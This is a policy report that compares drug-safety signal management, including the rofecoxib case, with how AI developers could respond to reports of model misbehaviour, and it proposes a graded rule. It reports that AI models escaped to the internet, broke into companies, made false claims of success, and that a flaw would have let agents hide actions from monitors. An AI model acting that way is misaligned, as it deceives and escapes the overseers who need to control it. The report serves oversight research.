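AstraZeneca's announcement of 14 March 2021 is a mild example. The company was right about clots in general, but it did not separate out the rare types, where the problem lay. Anthropic's revised diagnosis of its 2026 security-test incidents is closer to the subject of this report. To its credit, the company corrected itself, but that took about two months, so the deadline on a 30-day promise would have passed first.

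Drug regulators are only partly independent of the companies they regulate. Fees from companies make up most of EMA's budget, and the committee depends on companies for much of its data. The arrangement works reasonably well because the law sets the fees regardless of the verdict, the committee can see reports that the company did not send, and members declare their financial interests. An AI company could copy parts of this internally. The people who decide could report to the board instead of the head of product, receive no bonus tied to the release, and have direct access to the logs. They would still work for a company that loses money if they find a serious problem.

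### Outside assessors and auditors in 2026

The investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face is the best example so far of outsiders assessing an AI incident. METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI published separate accounts in late August. The outside investigators reached their own conclusions about motive, but they had no authority over what OpenAI did next, and there was no equivalent of the committee that considers a drug assessment report.

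Some companies have promised a more permanent arrangement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could read logs as events happen instead of reconstructing them weeks later. But they would also spend every day with the people they are judging, and might come to see problems as those people do. One way to limit this is to have the embedded evaluators validate signals and a separate off-site group decide on them.

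Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on advanced AI. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and the Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

An auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedure, for example whether it reviewed every report within five days, while an assessor decides whether the model did what the reports allege. A developer could therefore pass an audit with a procedure that never validates a signal. EMA's system requires both roles. Companies must audit their signal management regularly, and the committee separately judges the signals.

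State laws leave most of these decisions to the developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to hire an independent assessor for each incident. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its published framework. If that framework contains a misalignment trigger, a court might have to decide whether the developer should have treated the trigger's condition as met. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's approach, and the governor's office has announced an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

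| Arrangement | Access to evidence | Decides whether a signal is real | Power over the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA's committee | Everyone's reports, and company data on request | Yes | Its recommendations go to bodies with legal powers |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts over six days | Gave an opinion on one incident | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Could be continuous, depending on their terms | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms |
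| Auditor under the White House accord | Depends on the company | Not an auditor's usual task | None in law |
| California's attorney general | Published framework, incident reports and what an investigation obtains | Only if a case turns on it | Can ask a court for penalties |

A developer that wants outsiders to decide whether its trigger has been met would have to use a contract to give them the powers they lack. The contract would need to let them open a case without the developer's permission, see the logs and the register of closed signals, request reruns, and publish their conclusion after a fixed period for removing customers' data. It should also bar the developer from dismissing them while a case is open and set a fee that doesn't depend on what they conclude.

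## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

After assessing a signal, a regulator chooses a response, which can range from watching for more cases to taking the drug off the market. The choice depends on how likely the drug is to cause the harm, how bad the harm is, and what patients would lose without the drug. AI developers have a similar range of options, from reading more transcripts to withdrawing a model, but their published commitments seldom tie a particular response to a particular amount of evidence.

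### What drug regulators can do

The European Medicines Agency's risk committee, PRAC, can recommend one or more responses to a signal. The table shows the options the agency lists, plus letters to clinicians and suspension, which regulators can also use.

| Response | What happens | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | Reviewers watch for new cases | A few cases, weak or with other likely causes |
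| Request for data | The company analyses its own records, in its next periodic report or sooner | A plausible link with important facts missing |
| Safety study | The company studies patients who take the drug | A suspected serious harm that reports cannot settle |
| Change to the product information | The leaflet gains a reaction or a warning | A reasonable possibility that the drug is the cause |
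| Letter to clinicians | Doctors learn of the risk directly | A risk that calls for a prompt change in prescribing |
| Restriction | Some patients, doses or uses become off limits | Risks that outweigh benefits for those patients or uses |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Sales stop | Risks that outweigh benefits overall |

Only some of these standards appear in law. US labelling rules require a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", and a causal relationship "need not have been definitely established". The ordinary list of adverse reactions requires only "some basis to believe" there is a causal link. Under European law, regulators must suspend, revoke or change the approval of a drug whose risks outweigh its benefits.

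How regulators respond to a harm depends on more than how certain they are that the drug causes it. Thalidomide is known to injure unborn children, yet the FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with compulsory pregnancy tests and contraception. Regulators can suspend a drug on much weaker evidence if the suspected harm is fatal and patients have a good alternative.

### Acting before the cause is settled

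Regulators sometimes act before an assessment is finished because people could die if they waited. In Europe, a company can propose an urgent safety restriction on its own drug. If the authorities do not object within 24 hours, the restriction takes effect, and the company has 15 days to apply for a formal change.

The chikungunya vaccine review mentioned earlier shows how an interim measure works. In May 2025 EMA's committee had 17 reports of serious events in vaccinated people aged 62 to 89, two of whom had died. Many of these people had other illnesses, so the cause was uncertain. The committee temporarily barred the vaccine for people aged 65 and over while it investigated. In July it lifted the ban but advised doctors to vaccinate only people at significant risk of infection. The FDA, by contrast, suspended the vaccine's US licence in August. The two regulators may have differed partly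 because France was using the vaccine against a large outbreak on the island of Réunion, whereas few people in the mainland United States were likely to catch the disease.

A simple calculation captures the reasoning. Let p be the probability that the drug causes the harm, H the harm that a measure would prevent during the assessment if it does, and C the cost of the measure over the same period. Acting now is worthwhile if

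p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose a drug, if it is the cause, will kill 10 patients during a six-month assessment. Barring it for the frailest patients would prevent 8 of those deaths, but going without the drug would do them harm equivalent to 0.4 deaths. This restriction is worthwhile if p, the probability that the drug is the cause, is above 0.4/8, or 5%. Suspending the drug for everyone would prevent all 10 deaths but do harm equivalent to 4, so it is better than taking no action if p is above 40%. Compared with the restriction, however, suspension prevents only 2 more deaths and does additional harm equivalent to 3.6. The restriction is therefore the better choice even if the drug is certainly the cause.

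The same reasoning applies to AI. Taking away an agent's permission to delete files is much less disruptive than withdrawing the model, and may prevent most of the harm. A developer can justify this restriction while the probability of misalignment is still low, particularly since an ordinary fault would do the same damage.

### Rofecoxib and the heart attacks of 2000

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. It was designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, for a median of nine months. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000.

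| Outcome | Rofecoxib (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeding and similar events | 56 | 121 |
| Serious events among these | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks in the published article | 17 | 4 |
| Heart attacks, including three that the article left out | 20 | 4 |

Rofecoxib protected the stomach. Its users had 21 fewer serious stomach events, but they also had 16 more heart attacks, which cancelled much of the benefit.

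Merck argued that rofecoxib was harmless to the heart and that naproxen had prevented heart attacks in the other group. This was possible, because naproxen makes platelets less sticky, as aspirin does, and the trial had no placebo group to show the normal rate of heart attacks. The trial had excluded rheumatoid arthritis patients who needed aspirin for their hearts, so neither group had that protection from aspirin.

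The size of the difference was a problem for this theory. Aspirin cut heart attacks by 44% in one of its most favourable large trials. If naproxen worked as well and rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, the rofecoxib group should have had about 1.8 times as many heart attacks as the naproxen group. It had five times as many, 20 against 4. If the true ratio were 1.8, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. The published article included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks, which raises the figure to about 8%, so the three missing cases made Merck's explanation look noticeably better than it was.

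The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005, after learning that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before the paper came out. The authors replied that the heart attacks happened after the study's cut-off date for heart events. That cut-off was a month earlier than the one for stomach events, so the trial had counted the drug's benefits for longer than its harms.

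The FDA received the VIGOR data in June 2000, and its advisers discussed them in February 2001. That September, the FDA warned Merck about promotion that played down the heart attacks. The label did not mention the heart attacks until April 2002, 22 months after the data arrived, because the FDA could not order label changes then and had to negotiate the wording.

Meanwhile, Merck was testing rofecoxib against placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. Psaty and Kronmal, who studied company documents released in court cases, reported in 2008 that Merck's own April 2001 analysis had found significantly more deaths among patients assigned to rofecoxib. Merck's July 2001 report to the FDA counted only deaths during or soon after treatment, 29 on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, which made the difference look smaller.

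Merck withdrew rofecoxib because of the APPROVe trial, which tested whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. The trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people, so naproxen could not explain the result. Over about three years, 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, or roughly one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. The trial's safety board recommended stopping in September 2004, and within about a week, on 30 September, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

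### What the delay cost

Graham and colleagues (2005), in the *Lancet*, estimated that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States during its five years on sale. About 70% of that time came after the end of 2000, so if use had been constant, about 60,000 to 100,000 of the cases would have occurred after VIGOR was public. This is a rough guide to how many cases an earlier withdrawal could have prevented, since some patients would have switched to other painkillers that also raise the risk of heart attacks.

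Jüni and colleagues argued in the *Lancet* in December 2004 that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn years earlier. They pooled the trials in the order their data became available. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). They also estimated that naproxen reduced heart attacks by only about 14%. The pooled result is not fully independent of VIGOR, which supplied a large share of the cases, and the researchers did the work after the withdrawal, when they knew what to look for. Still, Merck or the FDA could have done the same analysis in 2001.

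Whether the evidence in 2000 justified withdrawal is debatable, but it did justify a prompt warning, advice against use by people with heart disease, and a trial designed to measure the heart risk. Nobody completed such a trial, and nobody tested the naproxen theory directly while the drug was on sale. Rofecoxib brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, so Merck lost nothing at the time by leaving the question open. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits over the drug.

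An AI developer can make the same mistake with a reasonable innocent explanation. If its new model makes five times as many false claims as the old one, the developer might say the old model was unusually honest. It should then have to name a test of that explanation and a date for the result, and limit the new model's permissions until the result arrives.

### How long withdrawn drugs stay on sale

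Rofecoxib's four years were not exceptional. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *BMC Medicine*, studied 462 medicines that regulators or companies withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. The median time from the first report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the drugs took between one and 15 years. The interval did not consistently shorten over the decades. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

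In 2015, the same researchers had studied 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths. For 47% of them, more than two years passed between the first reported death and the withdrawal.

These figures can mislead because the studies include only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. Many other drugs had equally alarming first reports that later evidence did not support, as with the GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts. Withdrawing every drug at the first report would have removed those too. The studies are stronger evidence that regulators were slow once reports had accumulated than that they should have acted on the first one. In 72% of the 462 cases, the evidence for withdrawal consisted of individual case reports, so many regulators eventually acted without a trial.

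An AI model may be on the market for only a few months, so even a one-year delay could mean that no rule took effect before the model was withdrawn.

### What developers now promise

Developers' safety frameworks contain conditions that concern misalignment, but these mostly describe what a model can do. The table lists the conditions in four documents.

| Document | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
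| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | A trusted system with wide access and some skill at subterfuge could plausibly commit sabotage | Publish an assessment of the risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model rated High or Critical for another danger may also be able to undermine safeguards | Show that the safeguards hold against a misaligned model |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control | Add mitigations, such as automated monitoring of its reasoning |
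| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | The developer judges that a risk, including loss of control, is not acceptable | Do not release the model, or restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its threshold in terms of what a system could do "if directed toward this goal". A model can therefore cross the threshold without ever having misbehaved, and one that misbehaves often may fall below it if it has little access to anything important. This is a sensible way to decide which models to examine, since a model with no access can do little harm even if it tries. But the threshold leaves open what Anthropic must do when reports suggest that a model above it has such a goal.

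Anthropic plans to publish reports every three to six months describing its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. As with New York's 72-hour rule, the period starts when the developer makes the determination. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

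The EU code comes closest to regulating a model's behaviour. It lists withdrawal and recall among the responses, but developers still set their own risk levels, which they can define partly by a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points to a similar gap in Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It recommends that such an argument specify what observed behavior would invalidate it. A developer that did this would have a trigger based on evidence from use. None of the four documents contains a procedure for deciding when a collection of misbehavior reports has met its condition.

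### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made a stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic kept the right to revise the policy, but many readers took the promise as a firm limit.

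On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research that would have required a detailed case about misalignment. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy and dropped the pledge.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose influence. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

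It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety.

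Even the term "highly capable" is hard to apply. One way to meet the definition is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI. This estimate does not automatically meet the condition, which concerns overall capabilities and uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much as its baseline. Under the policy, Anthropic now has to decide whether the two measurements differ enough to matter.

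The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long halt to all development, which could hand the lead to a less careful rival. It is weaker for small measures, such as taking deletion rights away from a suspect agent for a month or holding one release for two weeks, because these would hardly change who leads the industry. The company could have kept a firm promise for measures of that size.

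One regulator's rules bind all drug companies, so they do not face this problem in the same form. If the EMA requires a warning on a class of painkillers, no manufacturer gains by being the last to add it.

### The 2026 pauses

Both companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026 anyway, for different reasons.

On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, so the pause began on or about the day of the escape. That is very fast by the standards of drug safety, and OpenAI did not wait to establish why the model had done it.

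During the pause, OpenAI tightened its network restrictions and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training. It claimed only that the tests had found no easy way for an agent to get online without the monitors detecting it.

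The decision to end the pause depended much more on whether the models could escape than on why they tried. A regulator might similarly change a drug's packaging before it understood why patients were misusing the drug. But containment does not remove the models' tendency to try to escape, so the question of cause should have stayed open after training resumed.

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's decision to restart training when OpenAI made it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched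 all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In drug safety, by contrast, a company cannot end a regulator's suspension by announcing that it has solved the problem.

OpenAI also halted the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a model's release is like refusing to approve a drug, which is generally easier than withdrawing one because no customers depend on it yet. OpenAI's reported explanation did not include a test that the model would have to pass before release.

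In late November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the first stage of training the company's next model would start in January instead of November. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The company had moved staff to security and monitoring and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

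Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He considers six weeks a substantial concession, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

| Decision | What the company knew | When it acted | What ends the measure |
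|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | A model had reached the internet through a configuration error | On or about the day of the escape | Security repairs, which OpenAI judged sufficient after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra release | Researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour | Before release | No stated condition |
| Anthropic's training delay | No specific incident; security and monitoring needed work | Before training began | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress in January |

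Anthropic's delay supports its claim that it can still choose to slow down without a binding pledge. But without such a pledge, outsiders had no way to predict the decision and will have no standard by which to judge its end. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment depends on a change in the company's beliefs, which an outside assessor could not verify.

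### An illustration of a graded rule

The rule below is an untested illustration, and a developer would have to adjust the deadlines to its own products. It uses the thresholds, causality ratings and outside assessors described in earlier sections. A "confirmed pattern" here means that an assessment has established a cause, which European drug regulators do not require for a "confirmed signal".

| Evidence | Action | Deadline | What ends the action |
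|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag:** reports cross a preset threshold, or one report describes a listed act | Preserve the transcripts and the exact model; start reading the cases | Preserve within 1 working day; validate or close within 5 | A written reason for closing the case |
| **Validated signal:** the cases justify an investigation | Remove the permission that makes the act harmful; give the model no new access; start reruns | Restrict within 2 working days of validation; finish the assessment 30 days after confirmation | The assessors find the cause, and reruns show that a fix works |
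| **Probable cause in a grave case:** the assessors rate a misaligned aim "probable" or higher for one act of high gravity | Stop using the model with the tools involved, inside the company as well; hold the release of that model and its direct successors | Provisional rating within 5 working days of the report; stop within 24 hours of the rating | The assessors lower the rating, or verify a fix |
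| **Confirmed pattern:** the model repeats the act, and a misaligned aim is the probable or certain cause | Withdraw the model from every use where the act could do serious harm; publish the finding | Withdraw within 2 working days; publish within 14 days | A replacement passes tests that the assessors set in advance |

The actions for a flag and a validated signal do not require a finding about the model's aim, because severe harm often comes from ordinary mistakes. *Lessons from External Review* gives two examples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Neither involved an attempt to deceive. An agent with the same kind of access could do similar damage by mistake, so it makes sense to remove the access before determining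 its aim.

Leaving motive out of the early steps also avoids delays in responding. Anthropic's first account of its 2026 security incidents blamed a misconfigured test. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, a position it later retracted. A rule that made the first response depend on finding such goals would have required nothing until the company changed its position.

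In the example of Model M, 40 reports of false claims crossed the developer's threshold, so the reviewers have five working days to validate the signal. Because M can now release code without approval, the developer then has two more working days to make a person approve each release. Customers can keep using the model, but a false claim alone can no longer put untested code into use. If the assessors trace the false claims to long sessions in which M loses track of its work, the developer can fix that problem and let M release code without approval again. If M makes the claims mainly when it knows the tests have failed, the assessors may rate it as probable that M aims to appear successful, and the rule then requires a stronger response.

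The break-in at Hugging Face would have gone straight to the level for grave cases, because the assessors had rated cheating by forbidden means "probable" and the agents had attacked a real company. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer would not have, because the highest rating from public evidence was "possible". It would still have justified a review of a single report by whichever developer's model was involved.

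Some assessments will be inconclusive. The restrictions for a validated signal should then continue for another 30 days, and the outside assessors should have to state what evidence they are still waiting for. After 90 days they should either lift the restrictions or make them permanent for that version. This prevents the developer from waiting out a case and an assessor from keeping one open indefinitely on a vague suspicion.

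### False alarms

Such a rule should not constantly interrupt a developer's work, because most false alarms would end at the level that takes the least work. The same happens in Europe, where reviewers close most potential signals before they reach the committee. If the rule produced 300 flags a year that each took two working days to read, and 15 became validated signals that each took another 20 days, the total would be 900 working days, or about four full-time staff. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of automated alerts already place a heavy load on the people who check them, so a developer that sets its thresholds too low could still overwhelm its reviewers.

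False alarms do more damage at the higher levels, but drug regulators have learned that even a warning can do harm. In 2004 the FDA required its strongest warning on antidepressants because trials had found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young users. Lu and colleagues (2014), in the *BMJ*, estimated that antidepressant use among US adolescents then fell by 31% relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22%. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, so the size of the harm is disputed. But frightening patients away from a useful treatment does harm, and the news coverage may have had more effect than the warning's wording.

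In drug safety, the usual response to this problem is to choose the narrowest measure that prevents most of the harm, and to remove it when the evidence changes. The illustrative rule does the same. Wrongly holding a major release would still have serious consequences, so the rule requires a causality rating from people outside the product team for that step.

### Demands for more proof

The developer could instead delay the rule by asking for better evidence at every stage. Sometimes that request is right, as with the GLP-1 drugs, which more data cleared of causing suicidal thoughts. Acting on the first reports would have deprived patients of a useful treatment. But the open question about naproxen kept rofecoxib on sale for years.

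A 2007 US law, passed partly because of rofecoxib, lets the FDA require companies to run safety studies and change drug labels. After the FDA notifies a company that a label should change, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. Discussions normally last no more than another 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. The process takes about three months, whereas adding the heart attack information to rofecoxib's label took 22 months.

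A developer given only a deadline can still use all the time allowed. Interim restrictions encourage it to finish sooner, because a slow investigation then burdens the developer too. If Model M cannot release code without approval until the assessment ends, its developer has a reason to retrieve the transcripts quickly. When the developer requests more evidence, the assessors should also ask which result would persuade it to accept the restriction, because a developer that can't name one is not really asking for evidence.

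Drug safety practice works less well when the company holds the evidence and leaves some of it out, as Merck did with its analysis of deaths. Regulators can demand data, inspect company offices and impose fines, but they have to know what to ask for. An AI developer's outside assessors would have less power than regulators unless their contract gave them direct access to the logs.

### Penalties that discourage reporting

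If a report can stop a release, the people who depend on the release have a reason not to file it. The same problem exists for medicines, and drug law partly addresses it by penalising failure to report. US rules also make reporting less risky, because a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. In 2012 British inspectors found that the drug company Roche had collected about 80,000 reports through a US patient programme without properly checking whether regulators needed to see them. EMA then opened a formal investigation into the failure to report.

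This has worked better for companies than for doctors, who are seldom penalized for not reporting and still leave most reactions unreported. An AI company's staff are probably in a similar position, since nobody else may know what they saw. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and gives them a board member to report to if the complaint is about the officer in charge of the policy. An engineer who sees a model falsify a log may not know whether anyone has breached the policy, so the developer should extend these protections to reports of model misbehavior.

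A developer can also make the rule depend less on voluntary reports by counting false claims in a random sample of sessions, since an engineer who keeps quiet cannot lower that count. The developer should treat a reported near miss more leniently than a concealed one and never tie a team's bonus to a low number of reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that other dangerous industries routinely collect near-miss reports, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

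Outside inquiries are still useful when a company has not disclosed an incident. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Penalties can also discourage developers from making specific promises. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives the developer a reason to publish a vague one. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate compliance documents, and Calvin also criticizes the company's compliance framework for having no binding provisions on models used internally. Drug regulators write the reporting rules themselves, so a drug company cannot reduce its legal risk by promising less.
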